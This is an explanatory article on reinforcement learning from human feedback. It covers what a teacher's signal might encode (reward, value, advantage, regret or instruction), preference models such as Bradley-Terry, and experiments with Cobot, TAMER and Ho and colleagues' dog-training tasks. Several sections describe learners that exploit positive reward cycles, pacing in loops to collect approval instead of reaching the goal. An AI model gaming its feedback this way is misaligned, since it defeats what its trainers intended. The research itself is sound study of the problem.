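# What Human Feedback Signals Encode: Reward, Value, Advantage, Instruction or Outcome

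## Background: the quantities a feedback signal could stand for

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and it gradually changes its behaviour to collect more total reward. Normally a programmer writes the formula that produces the rewards, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write a good one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, where a simple formula over its sensor readings will often produce behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted.

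Alternatively, people can judge the behaviour. A teacher watches the learner act and presses one button for good and another for bad, or an annotator looks at two recordings and picks the better one. Researchers have trained simulated animals, robots, video-game players and language models on such judgements. The approach is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), that name came into use around 2021; before that, researchers mostly wrote of preference-based reinforcement learning.

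A teacher who presses a "good" button might mean that the learner's last action was valuable in itself, that it leads somewhere worthwhile, that it was better than what the learner usually does, or that it was the action the teacher wanted. The learning algorithm needs a single definite quantity, so someone has to decide which of these the press stands for. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, count this among the main difficulties of learning from such signals and note that each interpretation has led to its own type of learning method. Most of the candidate quantities come from the basic theory of reinforcement learning.

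### States, rewards and values

The standard model of a task that unfolds step by step is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the learner can be in), a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function $r$ that assigns a number to each step. The process is called "Markov" because the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule for choosing actions, and it may be probabilistic.

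One example is a corridor of five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5. The state is the learner's cell, and the actions are left and right. Every step has a reward of −1, including a step left from cell 1, which leaves the learner in place. Entering cell 5 ends the task.

The return is the sum of rewards from now until the task ends, possibly with later rewards scaled down:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

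The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. At $\gamma = 1$, all rewards count equally. The corridor uses $\gamma = 1$, so a straight walk from cell 1 to cell 5 has a return of −4. At $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts. A learner in the corridor would have no reason to go right, since a step in either direction gives the same reward.

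Three further quantities describe what to expect from a given way of acting. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ for a learner that follows policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the learner takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The advantage is the difference between them:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses chess to illustrate $V$, $Q$ and the advantage. $V$ scores a position for a given way of playing, and $Q$ scores the position together with the next move. The advantage is how much better that move is than the player's usual play.

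A policy is optimal if no other policy does better from any state, and an asterisk marks its values. In the corridor, the optimal policy is to go right everywhere, and each state's value is minus the number of steps left, so $V^*(1) = -4$, $V^*(3) = -2$ and $V^*(5) = 0$. From cell 3, a step right gives a reward of −1 and leads to a cell with value −1, so $Q^*(3,\text{right}) = -2$ and the optimal advantage is 0. A step left gives a reward of −1 and leads to a cell with value −3, so $Q^*(3,\text{left}) = -4$. Its optimal advantage is −2 because the learner has wasted that step and will need another to undo it. An optimal advantage can never be positive, because no action improves on the optimal policy.

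The advantage can be positive when it is measured against a worse policy. If the learner chooses each step's direction by tossing a fair coin, it needs an average of 18 steps to finish from cell 2, 14 from cell 3 and 8 from cell 4. A step right from cell 3 then has an action value of −1 − 8 = −9 and the state value is −14, so the advantage is +5. The same step therefore has a reward of −1, an optimal action value of −2, an optimal advantage of 0 and an advantage of +5 over coin-tossing. A teacher who types a number after watching that step could mean any of these four quantities, which differ in sign as well as size.

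### Judging one behaviour or choosing between two

Most feedback is either evaluative feedback or a preference. Evaluative feedback is a signal about a single piece of behaviour, such as a button press, a slider setting or a treat. It usually arrives while the learner acts and is about what the learner has just done. To give a preference, an annotator compares two segments, which are short stretches of recorded states and actions, and says which is better. Christiano and colleagues used video clips of one to two seconds and also let people answer that the clips were equally good or that they could not compare them.

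Ratings and comparisons have different weaknesses. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a rating of a single item has no reference point, so the person has to keep their ratings consistent. A comparison provides a reference point and is generally easier to give, but each answer carries little information. Kaufmann and colleagues also classify feedback by the person's intent, such as whether it is meant to evaluate or instruct, which an observer cannot always tell from the signal alone.

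Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the two forms are more alike than they look. They treat every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options, even when the person never saw the options. For a comparison, the options are the two recordings. For a reward or punishment, they are what the robot did and what the person expected it to do, and approval means choosing the actual behaviour over the expected one. A teacher who expected the learner to take six steps from cell 1 would then approve of a four-step walk, while a teacher who expected four steps would have no reason to press either button. This brings all feedback into one formula, but it relies on the substantive assumption that teachers compare behaviour with what they expected.

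### Why the learner has to assume something about the person

No amount of data removes the need for such assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour, mistakes and biases included. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them (trivially, the planner that produces this behaviour no matter what the person wants). Even perfect knowledge of how someone acts therefore doesn't rule out any reward function.

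The paper's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy in science, fails too. If we reverse both the goals and the decision-making in a sensible account of a person, so that she wants the opposite and acts against what she wants, the new account predicts the same behaviour and is hardly more complicated. Some plainly absurd explanations are even simpler than the sensible one, such as that she wants nothing and acts as she does anyway.

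The proof covers people's actions in general, so it also applies to giving feedback. Suppose an annotator watches one learner walk from cell 3 to cell 5 and another walk from cell 3 to cell 1, and prefers the walk to cell 1. She may want the learner in cell 1, or she may want it in cell 5 but have mixed up the two ends of the corridor. A learner can infer her goal from her answer only after someone has assumed how her goals and beliefs produce answers. However, the proof only rules out inferring goals and planner together from behaviour alone. Researchers can still give people a task whose rewards everyone knows, collect their feedback, and check which assumption fits it best.

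### From scores to choices

For comparisons, almost all such assumptions share one skeleton. The annotator attaches a score $f(\sigma)$ to each segment $\sigma$ and tends to choose the higher one, with some noise. The probability of preferring $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_2$ is

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{f(\sigma_1)}}{e^{f(\sigma_1)} + e^{f(\sigma_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(f(\sigma_1) - f(\sigma_2))}}$$

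Dividing the top and bottom of the middle expression, known as the Boltzmann form, by $e^{f(\sigma_1)}$ gives the logistic function on the right, so the probability depends only on the difference between the scores. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, 1 gives 0.73, 2 gives 0.88 and 4 gives 0.98. Statisticians call this rule the Bradley-Terry model, in which each item has a positive strength $p$ and beats its rival with probability $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$; setting $p = e^f$ gives the formula above. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

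There are two justifications for using the logistic curve. Kaufmann and colleagues describe one, which supposes that the person perceives each score with a random error and picks whichever looks larger. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, the logistic rule follows exactly. Jeon and colleagues instead derive the rule as the description that assumes the least about someone whose choices fall short of the best option by some fixed amount on average. Both arguments concern only the shape of the noise, so they don't help determine what $f$ should be.

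A separate parameter, the rationality coefficient $\beta$, can multiply the scores to set how noisy a person's choices are. At $\beta = 0$ she picks either option with equal probability, and as $\beta$ grows she picks the higher-scoring one almost every time. Multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect, so when the rewards are unknown, we cannot tell from the data whether an annotator is careful with weak preferences or careless with strong ones. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes however obvious the better clip is.

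Fitting works backwards from the answers. The learner starts with some adjustable function, today usually a neural network, computes the probability of every recorded answer under the choice rule, and adjusts the function to make those answers as probable as possible. In practice it minimizes the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1)\big]$$

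The sum runs over all the pairs in the data. The label $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ is (1, 0) if the annotator chose $\sigma_1$, (0, 1) if she chose $\sigma_2$ and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. If the current function gives the annotator's answer a probability of 0.98, that answer adds 0.02 to the loss. The opposite answer would add about 4, so confident mistakes have the most influence on the fit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the same loss trains the reward models behind language models, with one score for each whole reply.

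In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) write a segment's score as a sum over its steps, $f(\sigma) = \sum_t g(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, and leave $g$ open. It is the reward function if people judge segments by reward, and the optimal advantage if they judge by the quality of decisions. The data, the loss and the fitting procedure can be identical in both cases, so the engineer still has to decide which of the two the fitted function represents.

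### Three walks in the corridor

Three segments of two steps each are enough to distinguish the main scores. In segment A the learner starts in cell 3 and goes right twice, finishing the task. In segment B it starts in cell 3 and goes left twice. In segment C it starts in cell 1 and goes right twice, ending in cell 3.

The partial return is the sum of rewards inside the segment, which is −2 for all three. Regret adds up how far each decision fell short of the best one, so it is the sum of the optimal advantages with the sign reversed. Where chance plays no part, the values of the cells in between cancel and regret takes a simpler form:

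$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[\text{partial return} + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big]$$

For B this gives −2 − (−2 − 4) = 4, made up of two wasted steps and two more to undo them. Reward plus end value is only the part in square brackets.

| | A: 3 → 4 → 5 | B: 3 → 2 → 1 | C: 1 → 2 → 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Value of start cell | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Value of end cell | 0 | −4 | −2 |
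| Regret | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Reward plus end value | −2 | −6 | −4 |

Under the choice rule, an annotator who judges by partial return should pick A with probability 0.5, because A and B are equal. If the annotator judges by regret, where lower is better, the gap is 4 and the probability is 0.98. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) illustrate the point with a similar pair in a two-dimensional grid, and suspect that their readers will prefer the segment with lower regret.

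Every decision in segments A and C was right, so regret gives a 0.5 probability that an annotator prefers A. Reward plus end value gives 0.88, because A ended at the goal and C ended two steps short of it. An annotator who prefers A is giving the learner credit for having started closer to the goal. The probability that C is preferred to B is 0.98 by regret, 0.88 by reward plus end value, and again 0.5 by partial return.

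Changing the rationality coefficient can move probabilities such as 0.98 and 0.88 closer to or further from 0.5, so the difference between them is weak evidence about which quantity a person's preferences follow. Predictions of exactly 0.5 are more useful because the coefficient doesn't change them. A consistent preference for A over B is therefore evidence against partial return, and a consistent preference for A over C is evidence against regret.

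### The candidate readings

Researchers have not settled on what a feedback signal encodes, even for pairwise comparisons. *SP3O* (2026) proposes another preference model, intermediate between partial return and regret. The main candidates follow.

- Feedback is a reward for the step or steps just taken, which the learner should add up and maximize over time; for a segment, the sum is the partial return.
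- Feedback is an action value, which already takes in everything that will follow from the action, so the learner need only pick the action with the highest predicted feedback.
- Feedback is an advantage over the learner's current behaviour, and praise for a good action should fade as the action becomes routine.
- Feedback is an optimal advantage, or over a segment the negated regret, and it grades decisions against the best ones available whatever came of them.
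- Feedback is an instruction, a sign that an action was right or wrong, whose size the learner should not treat as a quantity to accumulate.
- Feedback is a change in expected return, the reward collected plus the value of the end state minus the value of the start state, which equals negated regret in the corridor but includes luck wherever chance plays a part.
- Feedback is reward plus end value, which measures how things stand at the end of a segment and makes no allowance for where it began.
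- Feedback is a bootstrapped return, the reward collected plus the person's own estimate of what will follow, which Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, proposed so that a learner could allow for people whose estimates are wrong.

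## Feedback as a reward to accumulate or a value to act on

The oldest way to use a person's signal is to give it to an ordinary reinforcement learner as reward. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues did this in *Cobot* (2001) with a program of the same name in LambdaMOO, an online world where people chatted by typing. Every few minutes Cobot took one of nine actions, such as proposing a topic, introducing two users or staying silent. Anyone could type a command to reward or punish it, and gestures that users already made to one another, such as a hug or a spanking, counted as weaker signals. Cobot treated any signal that arrived before its next action as feedback on the action it had just taken. The learning algorithm then passed part of the credit back to earlier actions, as it would with any reward.

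Over five months in 2000, 254 users gave Cobot 3,171 rewards and punishments. Cobot learned successfully for the few users with clear preferences, even though the average reward fell, which would normally suggest that learning had failed. The most active of these users gave feedback on 594 actions and liked roll calls, a word game in which users chime in with a phrase. The policy Cobot learned for this user chose roll calls 99% of the time, while the user's feedback became rarer. Isbell and colleagues attribute the falling average partly to boredom and partly to satisfied users seeing no need to keep rewarding correct behaviour. The reward in a Markov decision process doesn't decline because the learner has become good at the task, so the first large trial to treat feedback as a reward to accumulate produced evidence against that interpretation.

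### TAMER: predict the signal and take the highest

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) proposed a different use of the same signal. Reinforcement learning is hard largely because a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, and the learner has to work out which action that was. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive teacher does this work for the learner, because she can think about where an action will lead and then approve or disapprove within moments. If her signal already accounts for the future, the learner doesn't need to add up later signals. It only has to predict the signal $H(s,a)$ she would give for each action $a$ in the current state $s$, and take the action with the highest prediction.

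They called the method TAMER, for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". In its simplest version, the program repeats four steps:

1. It describes the current state and each available action by a list of numbers $f$, predicts the teacher's signal for each action as a weighted sum $w \cdot f$, and takes the action with the highest prediction.
2. It adds up the teacher's presses until the next time step, with +1 for approval and −1 for disapproval. The total is $h$.
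3. If $h$ is zero it changes nothing, because the teacher may have looked away or may be satisfied.
4. Otherwise it corrects its weights in proportion to the error in its prediction, with a small step size $\alpha$:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(h - w \cdot f)\,f$$

TAMER is reinforcement learning with a discount factor of 0, where reward and action value are the same. It needs no random exploration in most tasks. When the teacher punishes a bad action, the feedback predicted for that action falls until another action has a higher prediction, and the program tries that one.

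Fast tasks need an extra step, since people take at least 0.2 seconds to react and the learner may have moved on by then. TAMER assumes that each press is about a single action and divides the credit according to how likely each recent action is to be the one. If $p(x)$ is the probability density of a delay of $x$ seconds, an action that began $t_i$ seconds before the press and ended $t_{i-1}$ seconds before it receives the credit

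$$c_i = \int_{t_{i-1}}^{t_i} p(x)\,dx$$

One of the test tasks was mountain car, in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it is fast enough to climb one of them. Each step lasted about 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely. If a press comes at the end of a step, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 0.25, and the two before that get 0.375 each. The program then replaces $f$ in the update with the sum of these steps' features, each multiplied by its step's credit.

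TAMER learned quickly. When nine people trained it to play Tetris, it cleared about 66 lines on average by the third game. The best program that also updated after every move had needed 120 games to reach 50. Other programs cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. In mountain car, learners trained by 19 people did better on average over their first 20 attempts than a standard reinforcement learner that received the task's real reward.

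### The positive reward cycle

A learner that adds up human feedback can go wrong in a way that TAMER can't. A positive reward cycle, which Knox and Stone call a positive circuit, is a loop of actions that returns to its starting state with a net gain in reward. Suppose that a teacher in the corridor gives +1.5 for every step right and −0.5 for every step left. From cell 4, a step right finishes the task and earns 1.5. A step left costs 0.5, but the step back to cell 4 then earns 1.5, and the learner can repeat the pair for ever. Starting from cell 4, the loop is worth

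$$\frac{-0.5 + 1.5\gamma}{1 - \gamma^2}$$

At a discount factor of 0.9, looping between cells 3 and 4 is worth about 4.5, three times the reward for finishing. A learner that maximizes the teacher's signal therefore walks from cell 1 to cell 4 and then paces between cells 3 and 4. Looping is better at any discount factor above about 0.76. At 0.99 the loop is worth almost 50, so the teacher would have to give about 50 for the last step to make finishing worthwhile, and at 1 no finite reward would be enough. TAMER goes right from cell 4 because it compares only the immediate feedback for each move, which is +1.5 for right and −0.5 for left.

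The general level of the rewards causes this, since the difference between a good step and a bad one is the same in every version of this teacher. If she subtracted 1.5 from both rewards, she would give 0 for right and −2 for left, which are the optimal advantages in cells 2 to 4. Each round of the loop would then lose 2 points, so the learner would finish at once. TAMER's choices would not change, because it only compares actions within a state. Ho and colleagues later used such cycles to test whether people intend their rewards to be added up.

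### How far ahead should the learner look?

The problem arises only if people reward generously, and they do. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012), Knox and Stone reexamined an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal and found that 16 of 18 teachers gave more rewards than punishments in the first quarter of training, when the learner was at its worst. In their own data from Tetris and mountain car, 45 of 46 teachers gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris teachers whose learners couldn't clear ten lines a game gave mostly positive feedback.

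Designers seem to have adjusted to this without noticing, by choosing lower discount factors when the reward comes from people. When a programmer writes the reward function, the discount factor is rarely below 0.9. Knox and Stone collected the values from earlier work with human teachers, partly by writing to the researchers, and found 0.7 for Cobot and 0.75 or 0.9 for most other systems. One system used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead counted for only 13% of an immediate one.

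Knox and Stone then tested the effect of the discount factor directly. They took the 19 models of teachers' signals from the mountain-car study and used each as the reward function for a reinforcement learner, at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Each learner had 4,000 attempts of at most 400 steps. At a discount factor of 1, the learners for all 19 models ended up never reaching the top, and at 0.99 the same happened for 18 of the 19. Many of the learners at 1 had started well before failing, and the five that Knox and Stone watched were all moving in loops. For every model, the learner collected more predicted approval at 1 than at 0, but it was worse at the task the teacher wanted done.

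These teachers had worked with TAMER, so they might have adapted their feedback to a learner that looks only one step ahead. In a second experiment, each person therefore trained a learner that used the discount factor under test. The 42 participants, recruited online, taught a simulated robot to find water in a 30-cell maze whose shortest route took 19 steps. Each session ended after five successes or 300 steps. The learner replanned about 40 times per step, which kept its behaviour close to optimal for its current model of the teacher, so poor planning is unlikely to explain the differences between the groups.

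The higher the discount factor, the fewer learners succeeded five times. The difference was clear between 0 and 1 (p = 0.0006) and between 0 and 0.9 (p = 0.03), but not between 0 and 0.7. Within each group, the learners that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of reward to punishment than all those that did. Knox and Stone also searched the maze for loops and found that 35 of the 42 teachers, including half of those who mostly punished, had created at least one positive reward cycle.

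### When the task has no end

A positive reward cycle competes with the goal because reaching the goal ends all further reward. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, removed this penalty by sending the learner back to the start whenever it reached the water, so that for the learner the task never ended. In a corridor that works this way, always going right earns 1.5 per step forever, which is worth 15 at a discount factor of 0.9, while pacing between cells 3 and 4 is worth 4.5. Raising every reward by the same amount no longer changes which policy is best, because no policy can gain by making the task last longer.

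The researchers repeated the maze experiment with 107 teachers, and the effect of the discount factor largely disappeared. With a discount factor of 0.99, 19 of 23 learners reached the water five times within 300 steps, the highest rate of any group. Generous teachers now tended to have more successful learners, as one would naively expect.

Looking ahead also helped some learners cope with changes to the task. Knox and Stone took the learners that had succeeded and blocked the best route just before the goal. Nine of the 19 trained with a discount factor of 0.99 found another way, compared with one of 14 at 0.9, one of 12 at 1 and none at lower values. Eighteen of those 19 also reached the goal from each of ten starting cells off the usual route. These learners had picked up something about where the steps were meant to lead, whereas a TAMER learner learns which step the teacher liked in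 each place.

The remedy depended on near-perfect planning, which is possible in a task with 30 cells but not in most real tasks. When Knox and Stone tried a planner that, like most practical algorithms, mainly updates its estimates for places near the learner, the median time to the first success rose from 70 steps to 250. They suspect that positive feedback is again the cause, because every place starts with a value of zero and positive feedback makes the places the learner has already visited look better than the unexplored route to the goal. They therefore still recommended learning from immediate feedback alone for practical use.

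A teacher can avoid positive reward cycles by only punishing, but that works only if reaching the goal is the only way to end the task. When Knox and Stone added a pit that was closer to the start than the water was, falling into it became the quickest way to end the constant punishment. With the near-perfect planner, the version of the task without an end again did much better.

### Do people therefore give values?

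TAMER works whenever the best action in each state gets the highest signal, so its success doesn't establish that people's feedback is an action value. Several of the candidate quantities meet that condition. In cell 3 of the corridor, a step right scores higher than a step left under action value, optimal advantage and a simple mark for right or wrong. Only the corridor's own reward doesn't distinguish the two steps, since it is −1 for both. TAMER's success therefore counts against the idea that teachers reproduce the task's reward, but leaves the other readings open. Knox and Stone's participants described strategies consistent with marking steps as right or wrong.

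The failures at high discount factors don't point to values in particular either. Any signal that is positive often enough creates cycles, so teachers' habit of encouraging the learner would explain the failures as well as foresight would. The results from the maze without an end are even evidence against literal action values. If a teacher gave each step in an endless ten-cell corridor its action value in the original task, a learner walking the whole corridor would average −5 per step, because the values far from the goal are low. Pacing between the last two cells before the goal would average −2.5 per step, so a far-sighted learner would stay there. The maze's route was about twice as long, yet most learners at 0.99 kept completing it, so their teachers' signals can't have risen steeply towards the goal, as action values would.

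Teachers also changed their feedback to suit the learner. In the original maze, everyone who trained a learner with a discount factor of 0 gave more reward than punishment, while most of those at 0.99 and 1 gave more punishment. One teacher at 0.9 reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. Knox and Stone argue that adaptation has limits, because teachers may find it very unnatural to avoid every positive reward cycle, and the 35 models with cycles support their argument. But if people adapt even partly, the balance of reward and punishment depends on the learner, so an experiment can't measure it as a fixed property of human feedback.

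In 2012 Knox and Stone wrote that a discount factor of 0 needed more study before anyone could call it ideal, and that "human reward" might turn out to be the wrong name for the signal. Their experiments do support the practical advice that, in a task that ends at a goal, a learner shouldn't add up a teacher's approval as if it were ordinary reward.

Later researchers kept TAMER's method of predicting the trainer's feedback and choosing the action with the highest prediction. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) extended it to tasks with far more complex states by using a deep neural network as the predictor. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) reports that the resulting program outperformed its trainers, so a teacher who can judge the task well doesn't need to perform it well. It also describes DQN-TAMER,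 which trains a TAMER learner alongside one that maximizes the task's own reward and averages their policies.

TAMER's assumption that the signal depends only on the state and the action has held up less well. Knox and Stone suspected from the start that teachers raise their standards as the learner improves, so they gave recent feedback more weight. COACH, a later method, defines feedback as dependent on the learner's current behaviour. Christiano and colleagues revived the practice of adding up predicted rewards when they fitted a reward function to pairwise preferences and gave it to a standard reinforcement learner.

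## Experiments on whether people reward to reinforce or to communicate

For Knox and Stone, positive reward cycles were an obstacle to training. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, used them to test what teachers mean by a reward. Suppose that parents give a two-year-old candy for using the toilet. They may intend the candy as reinforcement, expecting him to use the toilet again to get more. Or they may intend it mainly as a message, expecting him to conclude that using the toilet was the right thing to do. They give him the candy either way, so a single action can't distinguish the two hypotheses. A longer task can, because only a teacher who wants to reinforce has to avoid creating positive reward cycles.

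### Two kinds of learner

For each hypothesis, Ho and colleagues specified the learner that the teacher would have in mind. The reward-maximizing learner treats feedback $f$ as an ordinary reward and takes the action with the highest optimal action value.

The alternative is action signalling, in which the learner takes reward and punishment as signs that an action is right or wrong. This learner assumes that the teacher has a target policy $\pi^*$ in mind, with one correct action in each state. It uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each target policy is after a history $h$ of states, actions and feedback:

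$$P(\pi^* \mid h) \propto P(\pi^*) \prod_i P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi^*)$$

Here $P(\pi^*)$ is the learner's initial belief about what the teacher might want, and the product is the probability of all the feedback so far if $\pi^*$ were the target. In each state, the learner takes the action that is most likely to be correct.

For live teaching, Ho and colleagues set the likelihood of feedback $f$ to $1/(1+e^{-2f})$ if the action was correct and $1/(1+e^{2f})$ if it was wrong. Each signal therefore multiplies the odds that the action was correct by $e^{2f}$, the ratio of the two likelihoods. On their scale from −1 to +1, a reward of +1 multiplies the odds by about 7.4, a punishment of −0.5 divides them by about 2.7, and a neutral response leaves them unchanged.

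Suppose a teacher in the corridor gives +1 for a step right and −0.5 for a step left. A reward maximizer with a discount factor of 0.9 would again pace between cells 3 and 4 instead of finishing. An action-signalling learner in cell 4 starts with a probability of 0.5 that right is correct. One reward for going right raises this to 0.88, and one punishment for going left then raises it to 0.95. Pacing would only make the learner more certain that it should go right. It still uses the size of the feedback, but as a measure of how strong the evidence is.

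### Why the task has a garden

The corridor separates the two learners only if the teacher rewards more strongly than she punishes. If she gives +1 for a step forward and −1 for a step back, the two cancel and no loop yields a net reward. Ho and colleagues wanted a task with a loop that did, even when the teacher's rewards and punishments were equally strong, so they used a three-by-three grid of tiles. A virtual dog has to get from the bottom left to a house at the top right. The path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are a garden the dog should avoid.

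Leaving the garden is also correct, so the dog can gain reward by walking in a loop. It can go up, up and right along the path, then down into the garden, down again, and left to where it started. Four of these six steps are correct and two are wrong, so a teacher who gives +1 for each correct step and −1 for each wrong one gives a net +2 per loop. At a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted reward is about 4.1 for circling forever and about 3.4 for walking straight to the house.

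Ho and colleagues prove that a fixed pattern of feedback can't teach a reward maximizer the target policy if some loop yields more reward, because the learner ends up with whichever policy yields the most. A teacher can remove the loop by giving less reward for steps along the path or by punishing wrong steps more. If teachers think of their feedback as an incentive, we would therefore expect them to avoid these loops, or at least to remove them once the learner starts to use them.

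### Feedback on isolated steps

In Experiment 1a, 39 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, watched 24 dogs take one step each, covering every possible step on the grid. After each step, the participant set a slider with five marked points: a mild shock (−1), a scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0), praise (+0.5) and a few treats (+1). The dogs had different colours so that participants would not read the steps as one dog's progress.

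The participants also judged whether a dog would prefer certain sequences of feedback to nothing. Of the 39 participants, 35 said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises, which is what a moderate teacher would give for the six-step loop. Ho and colleagues used these answers to count the people who "knowingly" produced a positive reward cycle, so they didn't have to assume a discount factor or rely on the slider's numbers. A participant counted if she gave positive feedback for both halves of a walk back and forth on the path, or if she thought a dog would like the feedback she gave for a round trip through the garden. By this measure, 36 of the 39 produced at least one cycle. The mean net reward for the six-step loop was +1.20 on the slider's scale.

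In Knox and Stone's experiments, a general bias toward positive feedback could by itself have created the loops. That can't explain the loops here, because feedback averaged −0.03 over all the steps. These teachers punished about as much as they rewarded, but going round in circles still earned net positive reward.

Ho and colleagues then grouped participants by the similarity of their 24 responses, leaving out the two steps that start from the house. One cluster of 15 people rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones, as action signalling predicts. Another cluster of 16 rewarded any step onto a path tile and punished any step onto a garden tile, whatever its direction, so a dog that walked away from the house along the path still got a reward. Neither hypothesis had predicted this pattern, which Ho and colleagues call state training. The remaining eight people fell into several small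 clusters. The cluster sizes depend somewhat on the method. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report on the same experiment, used another measure of similarity and found 17, 17 and 5. Only one participant in that analysis gave feedback that looked designed for a reward maximizer.

Experiment 1b tested whether it mattered that the slider mixed physical reinforcers, such as a shock or a treat, with scolding, which is already a form of speech. It gave 40 people a purely physical scale (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and another 40 a purely verbal one (harsh scolding, scolding, praise, strong praise). Positive reward cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 people in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group, and the slider settings didn't differ detectably between the groups.

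### A dog that improves

Feedback on isolated steps may not show how people teach a single animal over time. A teacher might reward each step generously at first and plan to withdraw the rewards once the dog has learned the route. In Experiment 2a, 37 people trained one dog over eight "game days" of at most six steps each. The dog's improvement was scripted, but everyone rated the dog at least somewhat responsive to their feedback. It moved at random on days 1 and 2, got better until day 5, and was perfect on days 6 and 7. On day 8 it walked the six-step loop. Experiment 2b repeated this with 41 new people but included seven perfect days before the loop.

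| | Teachers | Perfect days before the loop | Mean net reward for the loop | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1a | 39 | none (isolated steps) | +1.20 | 0.83 to 1.61 |
| Experiment 2a | 37 | 2 | +0.67 | 0.31 to 1.06 |
| Experiment 2b | 41 | 7 | +0.19 | −0.17 to 0.55 |

In both experiments, people gave smaller rewards for correct steps as the days went by, but the rewards never reached zero. On the day of the loop, the fitted reward for a correct step on the path was still 0.65 in Experiment 2a and 0.43 in Experiment 2b. Ho and colleagues take this as further evidence that people reward to communicate, because a teacher who wanted to remove the loop could have cut the rewards much faster.

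The result of Experiment 2b is weaker than it sounds, because after seven perfect days the loop's net reward was no longer distinguishable from zero. An average teacher at that stage therefore gave a reward maximizer little reason to circle. Ho and colleagues reply that the experiment tested only one loop and that others may still have given a positive net reward. That's possible, but nobody measured them. The decline is also hard to explain with the action-signalling model, since a step is as correct on day 12 as on day 5. The 2015 report suggests that some teachers were trying to wean the dog off rewards, which makes sense with an animal that works for treats. Even in Experiment 2a, only 24 of the 37 teachers gave the loop a positive total.

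### Teaching learners that respond

In the third set of experiments, the learners actually learned, so a reward maximizer could find a loop and exploit it while the teacher watched. Ho and colleagues ran three versions with 180 people each. Each person taught one of six learners for ten game days of at most ten steps each.

Four of the learners maximized reward. Two of these were model-free and learned by trial and error which steps led to reward. The other two were model-based, so they had a map of the grid and used it to plan ahead. In each pair, one learner started with neutral expectations and the other with optimistic ones, which made it try unfamiliar steps first. The last two learners used action signalling. One began by treating all 2,592 possible policies for the grid as equally likely. The other considered only the 398 policies that would be best if each tile had a fixed reward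 of +1, 0 or −1.

In Experiment 3a, the learner was a dog that took a random step 20% of the time. Experiment 3b removed the random steps, so that the dog's behaviour always showed what it had learned. Experiment 3c replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom along a wooden floor without getting mud on a white carpet. His teachers could only praise or scold him.

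Before testing people, Ho and colleagues used simulated teachers to check that the task could be taught. A teacher that gave a large reward for entering the house and moderate punishments for entering the garden or walking backwards succeeded with all six learners. A teacher that also rewarded each correct step succeeded mainly with the two action-signalling learners.

The human teachers produced the second pattern of results in all three experiments. They taught every learner to stay on the path. The action-signalling learners then went into the house, while the reward maximizers typically collected rewards on the path without going in. Among the dogs, learners that were better at maximizing reward were harder to teach. People had less success with model-based learners than with model-free ones, and less with optimistic learners than with neutral ones. Ho and colleagues explain that the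 weaker learners sometimes kept to the correct route because they had not discovered that a loop gave more reward.

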